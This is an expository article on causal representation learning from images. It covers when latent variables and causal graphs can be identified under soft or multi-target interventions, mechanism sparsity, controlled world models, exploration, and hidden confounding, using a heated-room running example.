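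Even with the whole graph, the learner may still mix a variable with its surrounding parents, which are the direct causes it shares with all its direct effects. It can't mix in any other variable. For example, the air warms a glass of water on the far side of the room, but the heater's glow doesn't reach it. If the learner replaces the temperature Z₂ with Z₂′ = Z₂ + cZ₁, where Z₁ is the heater, then the water depends on Z₂′ − cZ₁, and the learner's graph needs an extra arrow from heater to water. The true graph has no such arrow, so c must be zero. The chair doesn't rule out this mixing, because it already has an arrow from the heater.

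The water solves the problem for air temperature but has the same problem. It has no effects in the model, so its only cause, the air temperature, counts as a surrounding parent. The same is true of any variable at the end of a causal chain. In a simulation with three variables in a chain, *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* recovered the first two one-to-one but recovered the third only as a mixture with the second, its cause.

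The main results for soft interventions are as follows.

| Source | Mixing | Mechanisms | Data | Variables recovered up to | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | Must satisfy linear interventional faithfulness | At least one soft intervention per variable | Mixing with ancestors | Ancestral order, or the full graph with the second condition |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | Linear | Almost any | One soft intervention per variable | Linear mixing with ancestors | Ancestral order |
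| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft intervention per variable | Linear mixing with surrounding parents | Full |
| Jin and Syrgkanis, linear case | Linear | Linear, with non-Gaussian noise | At least as many varied environments as variables | Linear mixing with surrounding parents | Full |
| Jin and Syrgkanis, general case | General | General | Several soft interventions per variable, grouped by target | Mixing with surrounding parents | Full |
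| *General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | General | Nonlinear, with Gaussian noise | Many varied environments | Mixing with surrounding parents | Full |

The linear theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis allows the environments to differ in almost any way, but every arrow must be present in all of them. The noise terms must have different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian, and the weights on each variable's causes must vary enough between environments. In the general case, the learner must know which interventions share a target, but doesn't need to know what the target is.

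Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that no method can do better in either setting. For every model that satisfies their conditions, they construct a rival model that also satisfies them and in which every variable contains all its surrounding parents. Assuming faithfulness does not rule out these rivals. In their simulations with linear models of five to ten variables, their algorithm recovered about 80% of the graphs. The limit was visible in one model that they examined closely, where the algorithm recovered the variables without surrounding parents accurately but made much larger errors on the others.

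Soft interventions can also require more data. In the worst case, Jin and Syrgkanis show, the number of single-node soft interventions has to grow with the square of the number of latent variables. The theorem in the last row of the table needs at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

environments. Here E counts the links in the graph after one ignores the arrows' directions and joins any two causes of the same effect, T counts the triangles among those links, and S counts the variables without effects. For one cause and one effect this gives 8 environments, and for a chain of ten variables it gives 56. Two perfect interventions per variable would come to 4 and 20. The comparison isn't quite fair, since that theorem doesn't tell the learner which environments share a target and allows several targets at once.

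The extra environments let the learner find the direction of the arrows from third derivatives. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, the log density is a parabola in any variable that has no effects, and its curvature doesn't depend on the values of the other variables. A cause also appears in the mechanisms of its effects, so the curvature in that variable generally varies if those mechanisms are nonlinear. The learner uses this difference to find a variable with no effects, removes it and repeats. If every mechanism is linear, all the curvatures are constant and the method can't distinguish causes from variables with no effects.

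### What a mixed variable is good for

Suppose the learner has chosen c = 1, so its second variable, which it labels the temperature, is Z₂ + Z₁. How much harm does this do?

The rival model still predicts the images exactly when the agent repeats actions it has already tried or combines them. With the dial turned up and the window open, the average true temperature is ½ − 2 = −1.5. In the rival model, Z₂′ averages 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the mixing function subtracts the average heater power of 1, which gives −1.5 again. Zhang and colleagues prove this for combinations of interventions with different targets, and use it to predict the results of double gene perturbations from single ones.

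The learner goes wrong when somebody buys an air conditioner and asks what the room will look like with the temperature held at 2. It holds Z₂′ at 2, which makes the true temperature 2 − Z₁, so it predicts a colder room as heater power rises. When heater power is 1.5 above average, it predicts an image of a room at 0.5, but the real room would be at about 2. The same error arises for any new action that the agent describes as setting or holding the temperature.

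The learner also misjudges how strongly the heater affects the room. With perfect interventions, the strength of an arrow was the same in every equivalent model. Measured the same way, in natural-log units, the arrow's strength in the undisturbed data is now 0.35 in the true model, 0.80 in the rival with c = 1 and zero in the rival with c = −1. If c = −1.5, the effect changes sign, giving Z₂′ = −½Z₁ + U₂, and an agent trying to raise its "temperature" will turn the heater down. An agent whose goal is a picture of a warm room would not make this mistake, because the rival predicts the right picture for every dial setting.

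The weaker guarantees are therefore enough for some purposes. The ancestral order indicates which actions can affect which variables, so an agent that wants to change the chair's temperature knows that heater power and air temperature are both upstream of it. The full graph adds which influences are direct. Variables without causes, such as heater power, are never mixed with other variables, so an agent can trust its estimates of them. When the learner recovers the graph and each learned variable mixes the true variable only with its surrounding parents, the learned variables also have the conditional independences that the graph implies, as Varici and colleagues show for linear mixing. An agent can use these independences to decide which variables it may ignore once it knows others, but not to set a temperature.

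### Getting the temperature back

The simplest remedy is a perfect intervention that the learner knows to be perfect. Varici and colleagues show that, with linear mixing, one such intervention per variable is enough for full recovery. Their 2023 algorithm uses the cut only to correct variables that have surrounding parents. In the room, temperature is the only such variable.

An agent can't confirm that its action is perfect by checking whether temperature is independent of heater power while the air conditioner is running, because it doesn't yet know which variable is the temperature. For any single linear intervention, some value of c makes Z₂′ and heater power uncorrelated. Two interventions on temperature provide a partial test. If the agent assumes that the air conditioner and the open window are both perfect interventions, the air conditioner requires c = 0 and the open window requires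 c = −½. No single variable satisfies both, so at least one of the interventions must be soft. But two soft interventions would pass the test if they left heater power with the same influence on temperature. The agent would also have to know that the two interventions share a target.

Knowledge of the machinery is better evidence. An engineer, for example, may have good reason to believe that an air conditioner can overpower the heater. But Varici and colleagues (2024) consider a robot arm whose latent variables are its joint angles, and point out that setting one joint may be a soft intervention, even though it sounds like a perfect one. The angles that the joint can reach may still depend on the other joints.

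Ahuja and colleagues use such ranges in place of the cut. In their example, two balls share a box, and the first ball's position normally restricts where the second can be. A soft intervention may weaken this restriction enough that the second ball can be anywhere in the box, even if some positions remain more likely than others. The possible pairs of values then fill a rectangle. Adding a multiple of one coordinate to the other slants the rectangle, so the learner can reject the mixture. In the heated room example, the possible values have no such edges because the Gaussian variables can take any value.

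Ahuja and colleagues' theorem for this case requires polynomial mixing and bounded variables, and guarantees what they call block-affine recovery. Suppose there are five latent variables, and an intervention makes the range of one independent of three others. Then one of the learner's variables is a linear mixture of at most two latent variables, and three of its other variables contain neither of those two. If the range is independent of all the others, the learner recovers one latent variable up to shift and scale. Perfect interventions in general have the same block-affine guarantee. Ahuja and colleagues recover every variable separately, up to order, shift and scale, by using interventions that hold each one at a constant value.

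An agent would find it hard to confirm that an action has freed a variable's range in this way. If heater power and weather were bounded, the possible pairs of power and temperature in the undisturbed room would form a slanted parallelogram. Subtracting power from temperature turns it into a rectangle, so a learner that wrongly assumed free ranges would recover the weather instead of the temperature. Ahuja and colleagues also tested a version of their method that uses ranges in passive data. The average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.91 to 0.99 when the true variables were independent and uniform, but only 0.59 to 0.73 when they came from causal models without independent ranges.

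A sparse graph also helps, as the glass of water did, and the agent can add objects to the scene that respond to temperature but not to the heater's glow. The agent has to be right that no arrow runs from the glow to these objects, and the theorems also need soft interventions on each one. The variable recovered for the object at the end of the chain is still mixed with its cause, but this may not matter if the agent only added that object to find the temperature.

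Extra kinds of data offer limited help. Yi and colleagues list methods that use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, with the same underlying noise, and others that use binary variables for interactions. Pairs reveal which variable changed, but they don't make a soft intervention perfect. For example, a pair of images might come from just before and just after the window opens, with the same heater power and weather. In the rival model, too, Z₁ stays the same and only Z₂′ changes, so the pair fits every value of c. Jin and Syrgkanis also consider such pairs hard to obtain, because they require direct control over the latent variables.

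A few thermometer readings would help more. If the learner knows that the remaining ambiguity is linear, the true temperature is aZ₂′ + bZ₁ + k for unknown constants a, b and k. Three exact readings determine them, as long as the three states don't lie on a line in the plane of Z₁ and Z₂′. For a nonlinear mixture, the agent would need readings across the range of heater powers and temperatures relevant to its task.

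## Actions that change several variables at once

Someone who drags the heater to the window and knocks the dial on the way changes two mechanisms at once. The density ratio would isolate the target if only one mechanism had changed, but here it includes both, and the learner cannot tell from this dataset alone how much of the difference comes from each. To separate them, the learner needs data from actions that change different combinations of variables.

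### Three variables, changed two at a time

This example adds the glass of water on the far side of the room. Heater power (Z₁) warms the air (Z₂), which warms the water (Z₃). People can turn up the dial, open the window or put an insulating sleeve over the glass, but in this example they always do two of these together. The learner then has three datasets besides the undisturbed images. In the table, 1 means that the action changes the variable's mechanism.

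| | Dial and window | Window and sleeve | Dial and sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater power | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Air temperature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Water temperature | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the log ratios of each variable's new mechanism to its old one. The log density ratio of an image is their sum over the targets, so the three datasets give

L₁₂ = r₁ + r₂, L₂₃ = r₂ + r₃ and L₁₃ = r₁ + r₃.

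The learner can calculate the left-hand sides from images. Solving for the first term gives

r₁ = ½(L₁₂ − L₂₃ + L₁₃).

With the dial setting from the earlier proof, this equals z₁ − ½, the same value as turning the dial alone would give. The same holds for r₂ and r₃. The equations have a unique solution because the table, read as a matrix, has a nonzero determinant of 2.

Now suppose that nobody ever changes heater power without also changing the air, or the air without heater power. Their two rows are then identical, the determinant is 0, and r₁ and r₂ only ever appear as a sum. Take the dial and the air conditioner from before, which together make power N(1, 1) and temperature N(2, ¼), independent of each other. A rival model could use

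Y₁ = Z₁ + 2Z₂ and Y₂ = Z₁ − 2Z₂.

The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is 1 − 4 × 2 = −7 in the undisturbed data and 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0 with both changes in force. So the rival model has an arrow between Y₁ and Y₂, and the action looks like a perfect intervention on both. This model fits as well as the true one, so the learner can recover power and temperature as a pair but can't separate them.

An agent can therefore use actions that each change several variables, as long as the actions differ enough from one another. Specifically, the table must have full row rank, meaning that no variable's row is a linear combination of the other rows. The agent needs no more actions than it would if each one changed a single variable.

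This is the condition in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, by Burak Varici and three colleagues. Their theorem also assumes that a variable changes in the same way in every environment that targets it, which is a strong assumption for everyday actions. If people open the window wider on the days when they use the sleeve, so that Z₂ = ½Z₁ − 3 + U₂ on those days and ½Z₁ − 2 + U₂ on the others, the terms for the air no longer cancel. The combination that should equal 2z₁ − 1 becomes 1.5z₁ + z₂ + 1.5, so the variable the learner recovers as heater power also depends on the temperature. The window can open by a different amount each time, but the distribution of those amounts must match across datasets. One could instead treat each version of a change as a separate unknown, but that requires more actions.

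### Finding the combinations without the table

The learner doesn't have the table and isn't told which variables each action changed, or even how many, so it has to find the right combinations by trial.

The algorithm in the same paper identifies the right combinations by their gradients. For each action, the learner takes the score (the gradient of the log density) of the images with the action and subtracts the score of the undisturbed images. The difference is the gradient of a log ratio such as L₁₂. The right combination for heater power depends only on z₁, so if the mixing is linear, its gradient lies along the same line in pixel space for every image. If a combination also depends on the air or the water, the direction generally varies from image to image. The learner therefore tries whole-number coefficients until the gradients line up, sets that direction aside and repeats the search.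 This puts the variables in a causal order, and a further round of the same test removes from each variable everything that isn't upstream of it.

It also explains why the theorem requires linear mixing. The sums of log ratios hold for any camera, but if the camera is nonlinear, the gradient of even the right combination changes direction from image to image, so the learner can't recognize that combination by a constant gradient direction.

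The test also needs a regularity condition. If one adds any rational multiple of the change in a cause to the change in its effect, the resulting gradient must vary in direction. The window that only makes the room 2 units colder violates this condition. Its log ratio is −2(z₂ − z₁) − 2, whose gradient has a constant direction, so a learner would accept the weather, Z₂ − Z₁, as a variable.

The search can take a lot of computation. With three variables, it covers only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which makes 27 combinations. With seven, the guarantee requires integer coefficients from −9 to 9, which makes about 890 million. In simulations with up to eight variables, coefficients from −2 to 2 were usually enough. The search also stays small when most actions have a single target and only a few have a second target.

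With n suitable actions plus data collected without interventions, the guarantees are as strong as those for single-target interventions. Soft interventions identify the ancestral order, and each variable up to a linear mixture with its ancestors. Perfect interventions identify every variable up to order and scale if each mechanism has additive noise. They also identify the whole graph if each cause and its direct effect remain dependent no matter which other variables are conditioned on.

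In the perfect case, the algorithm must identify which datasets involved an intervention on a given variable. Suppose it has heater power and the mixture Y₂ = Z₂ + cZ₁. In each dataset, it subtracts the multiple of heater power that leaves the remainder uncorrelated with heater power. In the undisturbed data, that multiple is 1 + c and the remainder is the weather. With the air conditioner running, the multiple is c and the remainder is the true temperature. The algorithm looks for a dataset whose remainder is independent of heater power and whose multiple differs from the undisturbed one. A dataset recorded with a window open also passes this test, so the interventions must already be known to be perfect.

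The simulations used linear Gaussian systems and 100,000 samples per environment. With perfect interventions and ten recorded numbers, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.98 for four latent variables and 0.87 for eight. The algorithm recovered the graphs less accurately. It got an average of 0.75 edges wrong with four variables, when the true graphs had about three edges, and 9.7 wrong with eight, when they had about 14. The correlations may also overstate the method's accuracy. They were still 0.95 and 0.89 with soft interventions, where the theory permits mixing with ancestors, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the algorithm has separated a variable from its causes.

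Nobody has settled whether full row rank is necessary. A row of zeros, which means that no action targets that variable, is certainly a problem. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) proves that, in a class of linear models with unknown mixing, a continuous family of models fits every dataset if there are two or more variables that no action targets.

### Holding the targets still

The rank condition requires as many actions as there are latent variables. Lee and colleagues need far fewer because they assume that an action holds its targets fixed, removing both the influence of their causes and their random variation.

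With linear mixing, each latent variable moves the image along one direction in pixel space. When an action freezes heater power and the air, the images vary only along the direction for the water. In a larger system, each action leaves several directions free, and the learner finds the direction of a single variable by intersecting the sets that contain it. It infers which variables each action froze from the number of directions that different datasets share. This requires, for every pair of variables, one action that freezes the first but not the second and another that does the reverse. For n variables, 2⌈log₂ n⌉ well-chosen actions are enough, which is 12 for 64 variables. Lee and colleagues point out that any method needs at least on the order of log n actions, even if it sees every variable and knows every target.

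Recovering the graph also requires data collected without interventions at two noise levels. The ratio between the two noise variances must be different for every variable. The learner can then infer the graph's arrows from the two covariance matrices of the latent variables.

Lee and colleagues also prove how fast the estimates improve, which most work on identifiability leaves out. Suppose the learner has N images with d recorded numbers each, and no dataset leaves more than r latent variables free to vary. With high probability, the average error in the recovered directions is then at most of the order

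√(r log(dN)/N).

Using four times as many images roughly halves the error. The paper identifies only one earlier bound, for single-target interventions. It shrinks with the fourth root of N, so halving the error would take 16 times as many images. The number of pixels matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. The learner also recovers the graph exactly, with high probability, if the weakest arrow's strength is at least of order n√(log(dN)/N). With twice as many latent variables, detecting an equally weak arrow therefore takes about four times as many images. These rates assume that the data have no heavy tails, that the variances of the latent variables stay within fixed bounds and that the directions of different variables are not too close.

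Freezing the targets makes the small number of actions possible. The paper on multi-node interventions shows that a logarithmic number can fail if perfect interventions leave their targets random. Its counterexample has two variables, one action on each and no undisturbed data, and a model with an arrow produces the same distributions as a model without one. Undisturbed data might have helped, so the counterexample doesn't settle how many random interventions are needed when such data exist. The air conditioner in our room lets the temperature vary a little around 2, so even this unusually forceful action wouldn't count as freezing.

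### Nonlinear cameras

Both results assume linear mixing, which doesn't hold for a real camera. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* drops this assumption. It sets three requirements for a realistic theory: interventions may be soft, they may have several targets, and the learner knows neither the targets nor which environments share them. The paper proves that, for single-target interventions, knowing which ones share a target amounts to knowing all the targets up to relabeling, so theorems that give the learner pairs of interventions don't really have unknown targets. Of the earlier results for soft interventions that meet all three requirements, all but one assume linear mixing, and the exception recovers only an undirected graph.

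Another form of the rank condition applies here: the derivatives of the log density, up to third order, must change across environments in enough linearly independent ways. By the formula in the previous section, the chain from heater to air to water needs at least 14 environments, whereas the rank condition with linear mixing needed three actions and undisturbed data. A second theorem in the paper lets the variance of the Gaussian noise depend on the variable's causes.

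Suppose heater power and the weather are both latent variables, and both affect the air. The method recovers both arrows. It also recovers heater power and the weather separately, though its estimate of the air may mix in the other two. A method that stops at second derivatives returns an undirected triangle and may mix all three. The simulations covered only two graphs with three variables each, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs on anything the size of a real scene. A theory that lets any action have any set of targets also makes a causal model harder to refute.

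### Actions that each affect few variables

So far the learner has had information only about which images belong together. An agent usually also has a record of its own actions, and it can use that record if each part of an action affects only a few variables.

This principle, mechanism sparsity, comes from *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021). Their later and more general paper, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024), opens with an image of a tree, a robot and a ball. The learner receives the images and the commands to the robot. It fits latent variables and a causal graph to both, and among the graphs that explain the data, it favors those with the fewest arrows.

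Suppose, for example, that the room has three levers. The first moves the dial and the window, the second the window and the sleeve, and the third the dial and the sleeve. The true graph has six arrows from levers to variables. If some air temperature is mixed into heater power, the mixture also responds to the second lever, so the rival graph has a seventh arrow and the learner rejects it. If heater power and air temperature responded to exactly the same levers, mixing them would add no arrows, and the learner would fail as it did earlier with identical rows.

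Full rank doesn't guarantee that counting arrows will separate the variables, though. Suppose one lever affects both heater power and air temperature, and another affects only air temperature. The rows for the two variables are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have full rank. Mixing temperature into heater power adds an arrow, but mixing heater power into temperature adds none, because temperature already responds to both levers. From these actions alone, the learner recovers heater power, but its temperature variable may still contain heater power. Lachapelle and colleagues call such outcomes partial disentanglement, and they describe which variables can stay mixed with which for any given graph. They also count arrows from one moment to the next, so distinct patterns of interaction over time can separate variables that the actions don't.

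Their theorems cover nonlinear cameras and soft changes with several targets, and they come with examples of multi-target actions that separate every variable. The theorems require that effects vary enough and that latent variables don't influence each other within a single time step. Whether the room meets the second requirement depends on how often the camera takes a frame. If frames are a second apart, a change in heater power appears before the change in temperature. If they are an hour apart, both changes appear in the same frame, so the assumption fails.

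Sparsity can also help identify which latent variables each part of an action depends on, as in *CausalWAM* (2026). These dependencies show what the agent was responding to, but not what its action changed.

### What an action leaves alone

One can also start from the variables that an action doesn't affect. Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier identifiability results follow from one principle of this kind. Suppose a group of latent variables has the same distribution in two datasets, while any feature that depends on another latent variable has different distributions in the two. A learner that keeps enough information about the image and looks for features with matching distributions then recovers the group as a block. It may mix variables within the block, but not with variables outside it. This holds however many variables the action changes. The changed variables generally can't be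 recovered this way. Yao and colleagues prove an exception, but it requires those variables to be independent of the block.

In a causal system, an action can change the distributions of variables it doesn't target. Putting the sleeve on the glass leaves heater power and air temperature unchanged, so the learner can recover these two as a block. Opening the window changes the water temperature as well as the air temperature, so only heater power keeps its distribution. Turning the dial and opening the window together changes every distribution. The water still responds to the air as before, but to use that fact the learner needs a method that compares mechanisms rather than distributions.

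Yao and colleagues tested how much the recovery depends on causality with a deliberately unrealistic operation they named a "nintervention". In a simulated chain from Z₁ to Z₂ to Z₃, they replaced Z₂ with fresh random values but kept Z₃ dependent on the old ones, which no real action does. The learner still recovered the block of Z₁ and Z₃. The recovered block explained 86% and 87% of the variance in those two variables, and only 7% of the variance in Z₂. This was one small simulation with linear Gaussian latent variables, but it shows that methods built for interventions worked because two distributions stayed the same, and it made no difference that the change was not an intervention.

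The learner must know which datasets share an unchanged block, which requires some of the knowledge about targets that the rank condition does not need. Because an intervention cuts Z₂ off from its own effect, the same success gives the learner no information about the arrows.

### Whether one body acts in enough different ways

Every approach in this section requires some kind of variety, which the agent's body limits. A thousand pushes that all change the same variables add only one distinct column to the table. A robot whose world consists of seven joint angles and the three coordinates of a cup needs at least ten independent patterns of change to meet the rank condition.

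The condition can hold even when some actions change the same variable. An arm changes its own posture in every action, so posture, counted as one variable, has a row of ones. Suppose the arm sometimes moves a cup, sometimes a lamp and sometimes only itself. The rows are then (1, 1, 1) for the posture, (1, 0, 0) for the cup and (0, 1, 0) for the lamp, and their determinant is 1, so the condition holds. Without the actions that move only the arm, every action that changes the posture also moves an object. The rows become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition fails because the first row is the sum of the other two.

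Joints that always move together are harder to deal with. Kulkarni and colleagues noted that a task couples the joints of a robot arm, and coupled joints have identical rows. If the coupling comes only from the behavior policy, the agent can break it by moving differently. If the coupling is mechanical, no action can break it. The agent may then not need to distinguish the joints for its own planning, because it can never move one without the other, but it would need to distinguish them to predict what happens when a mechanic disconnects one.

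Data from robots at work probably contain less varied actions than the robots could perform. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) notes that collecting diverse robot actions is often slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that suboptimal actions are often underrepresented in the data. Those suboptimal actions may well be the ones that change variables in unusual combinations. The paper also observes that an action in a complex scene typically affects one object at a time. This favors the sparsity route, but one object usually involves several variables. For example, a push can change a cup's position and orientation together.

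Their remedy is to let the robot choose informative actions. One model proposes plausible future states, a second infers actions that might lead there, and a third predicts what those actions would do. The robot then tries the action whose predicted result is furthest from the proposed state. Across nine simulated tasks, the predictive model learned from data twice as efficiently with this method. But the method selects actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly, and these need not have new sets of targets. A robot could spend many trials on a cup that tumbles unpredictably and still change the same variables every time.

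## Actions chosen in response to the state

A tenant who turns on the air conditioner when the room gets hot produces data in which cooling coincides with heat. If the tenant is reacting to the temperature, and the images show it, the learner can compare moments when the room was equally hot but the tenant cooled it by different amounts. If the tenant is reacting to something the images don't show, such as a forecast of sunshine, moments that look the same to the learner were different for the tenant, and comparing them gives misleading results. This is another case of an unmodeled common cause, which is called hidden confounding when it affects both an action and its outcome.

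Theorems about invertible mixing functions usually exclude hidden confounding by assumption. If f is invertible, each image determines the whole state, including any part the agent reacts to. Everything outside the state counts as noise, and the theorems assume that the agent's choices don't depend on it. Images alone aren't enough to confirm that f is invertible or that the choices are independent of the noise.

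### When the images show what the agent reacts to

Even without hidden causes, an agent that reacts too predictably makes its own effects impossible to learn. Suppose the room has a reversible air conditioner. Let z be the temperature relative to its average, a the cooling power (negative when the machine heats) and z′ the temperature an hour later, with

z′ = Az + Ba + noise, A = 0.9 and B = −0.4.

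A thermostat sets a = z, so it cools harder the hotter the room is. The data then follow z′ = 0.9z − 0.4z + noise = 0.5z + noise. They determine only the sum A + B = 0.5. The table compares three models that fit the data equally well, for a room that starts 2 degrees above average.

| Model | A | B | Next temperature with the usual cooling (a = 2) | Next temperature with the machine off (a = 0) |
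|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cooling does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooling warms the room | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A thermometer and a complete record of the actions wouldn't help, because the thermostat never does two different things at the same temperature.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves when a learner can recover both the state and the effects of actions from images and a record of the actions. The dynamics are the same as in the example, except that z and a can have several components, which makes A and B matrices. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the state and the action. The behavior policy may depend on the state, but the state and action must be jointly Gaussian, and the state must have a standard Gaussian distribution at every step.

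The learner trains an encoder, which turns an image into a few numbers (its code), and a predictor, which takes the code and the action and predicts the next image's code. It minimizes the average squared prediction error. An encoder that gave every image the same code would bring the error to zero, so the codes must also have a standard Gaussian distribution. This kind of training, which predicts codes instead of pixels, follows Yann LeCun's proposal for a joint-embedding predictive architecture. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) had already analyzed how it recovers the state, but left the effects of actions open.

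The theorem needs two quantities to be positive. The representation margin decides whether the learner recovers the state. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the part of the next state that the current state and action predict. The margin is

γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Because each state variable has variance 1, an eigenvalue of R is the share of the variance in some direction that is predictable. If that share is λ for a variable, it is λ² for the variable's square, and no nonlinear feature of the state has a share above λ_max². Suppose the two eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5. Nonlinear features then reach at most 0.36, so an encoder that wants the smallest error has to use only linear combinations of the state. With eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.3, the square of one variable is easier to predict than the other variable, and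 the proof no longer goes through.

The conditional action variation decides whether the learner recovers the effects of actions. It is

ρ = λ_min(E[Cov(a | z)]),

the variance that remains in the action once the state is fixed, measured in the direction where it is smallest. For the thermostat, ρ = 0.

If both are positive, every encoder and predictor with the smallest possible error satisfy

code = Qz and predicted next code = Q(Az + Ba),

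where Q is an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The prediction is right for every state and action, including actions that the agent rarely takes. The proof needs no separate datasets, no single targets and no cut between a variable and its causes. Structure over time does the work that interventions did in the earlier proofs.

However, the learner recovers the state only up to rotation. In the scalar example, only the sign of the temperature remains unknown. With two variables, each learned variable can be an equal mix of the true ones, so the result is much weaker than component-wise identifiability and doesn't provide a causal graph. The standard Gaussian assumption also requires the state variables to be uncorrelated. Heater power and temperature are correlated, so in the room example the theorem would apply to uncorrelated combinations of the two, and the learner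 would recover an unknown linear mixture of them.

A rotation is harmless for some purposes. It preserves distances, so a planner that picks the action leading closest to a goal picks the same one in the learned coordinates as in the true ones. A little knowledge about the actions can also narrow down the rotation. If the agent knows that turning the dial changes heater power at the next step but temperature only later, then temperature is the one linear combination of the two learned variables that the dial leaves unchanged at the next step.

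The policy affects both conditions, which require the next state to be predictable and the action to be partly unpredictable given the state. A very strong thermostat with a = 2.25z would meet neither. The temperature would fully determine the action, and the next state would be z′ = 0.9z − 0.9z + noise. Each hour's temperature would then be independent of the last, so R would be zero and the learner could not find the temperature in the images. Klindt and colleagues saw a related failure when their method recovered the state of a simulated arm from random movement but not from goal-directed movement.

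### How much exploration is enough

Let the thermostat now add some randomness:

a = √(1 − σ²) z + ση,

where η is standard Gaussian noise that has nothing to do with the state. The conditional action variation is σ², so any exploration at all satisfies the theorem's second condition.

With σ = 0.1, the model in which cooling does nothing now predicts about 0.50z. Its average squared error on the thermostat's own data exceeds that of the true model by 0.4² × 0.1² = 0.0016. Unpredictable noise contributes about 0.75 to both errors, so the difference is easy to miss. If cooling instead varied around its usual level with a standard deviation of 1, the excess error would be 0.4² = 0.16, or 100 times larger.

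A second theorem by Zhang, Guan and colleagues generalizes this. For any small δ, some predictor has an excess squared error of exactly δ on the agent's usual actions and δ/ρ on actions that vary around the same average with variance 1 in every direction. With this kind of exploration, the factor 1/ρ equals 1/σ². The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor.

A rough calculation suggests that the danger is real with limited data. Even with a thermometer, a learner that estimates B by regression would need about 1,900 hourly readings, or 11 weeks, to put an effect of −0.4 two standard errors from zero. With σ = 0.01, it would need more than 20 years of hourly readings.

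When an agent has several controls, ρ depends on the direction in which its actions vary least. An agent that adds a lot of noise to both the dial and the window, but always moves them together, still has ρ = 0. Engineers have long known that they must excite a system in every direction to identify it, but the classical results assume they can measure the state directly.

The experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation maps and 100,000 transitions per run. In one set, Zhang, Guan and colleagues varied the representation margin and kept the actions fully random. Errors fell smoothly as the margin rose, with no jump at zero, so a positive margin is sufficient but apparently not necessary. In the other, they kept the margin positive and raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. With σ = 0, the model's predictions were accurate for the agent's usual actions but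 very inaccurate for other actions, and it couldn't separate A from B. Both problems shrank as exploration increased.

A planner then chose among 210 six-step action sequences by comparing each predicted endpoint with a goal. When the model had been trained with little exploration, the planner often picked sequences that ended far from the predicted endpoint. With wide exploration, this error nearly disappeared. The observations had two dimensions, the same number as the states, so these tests provide little evidence about learning from camera images. They isolate the effect of exploration well, because the learner recovered the state accurately throughout the second set.

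### When the agent reacts to something off camera

Replace the thermostat with a tenant who listens to the weather forecast. Let w be the heat that the sun will add over the next hour, with mean zero and variance 1. The camera faces a wall and doesn't show the sky. The tenant cools in advance, with a = z + w, and the room follows

z′ = 0.9z − 0.4a + w + noise.

Since w = a − z, the data also satisfy

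z′ = −0.1z + 0.6a + noise.

A learner that fits the next temperature to the current temperature and the action will estimate B = 0.6, which wrongly implies that cooling warms the room. More data will reduce the uncertainty of this estimate but won't correct it. The action varies widely at a fixed temperature, so the conditional action variation is 1, but the sun causes all of that variation.

Exploration still helps if the learner knows which part of the action was random. Suppose the tenant adds unrecorded noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner's estimate of B only moves from 0.60 to 0.59. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would be 0.10, which still has the wrong sign. If somebody records the noise, the learner can check how the next temperature changes with the noise alone. Each extra unit of random cooling lowers that temperature by 0.4, however sunny it is. Statisticians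 call a variable used this way an instrument. An agent that learns from its own actions can save its random draws, but an observer who only watches the tenant can't.

When the noise isn't recorded, a learner can sometimes at least reduce the errors that result. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a windy corridor next to a pool of lava. An expert who feels the wind walks forward when it is favorable and pauses otherwise, so in the recordings, walking forward almost always leads to the goal. A learner that can't observe the wind and copies the forward steps will sometimes be blown into the lava.

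The recordings don't show how often a learner that always walks forward would be safe. Suppose the expert walks forward 60% of the time and always stays safe. Walking forward was safe on those occasions, but nobody knows whether it would have been safe on the other 40%. The learner would therefore be safe between 60% and 100% of the time. These are worst-case bounds of the kind that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on the lower bound, and it reached its goals much more often than a standard method on simulated tasks with hidden confounding.

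The bounds become useless for continuous actions, because the expert takes any particular action with probability zero. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that similar actions have similar results, and that situations in which the expert chose similar actions are similar. The learner also has to assume how similar these results and situations are.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, aim for an exact answer instead of a range. In their example, doctors chose treatments partly by judging how frail each patient was, but the medical records don't include that judgment. Frailty lasts, so earlier observations contain information about it, and the method uses past and present observations as proxies for the hidden cause. It requires certain matrices of conditional probabilities to be invertible, which roughly means that different hidden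 conditions must have distinguishable effects on the records. The method can't handle the windy corridor, because Huang and colleagues draw a new wind at every step, so past observations contain no information about the next one.

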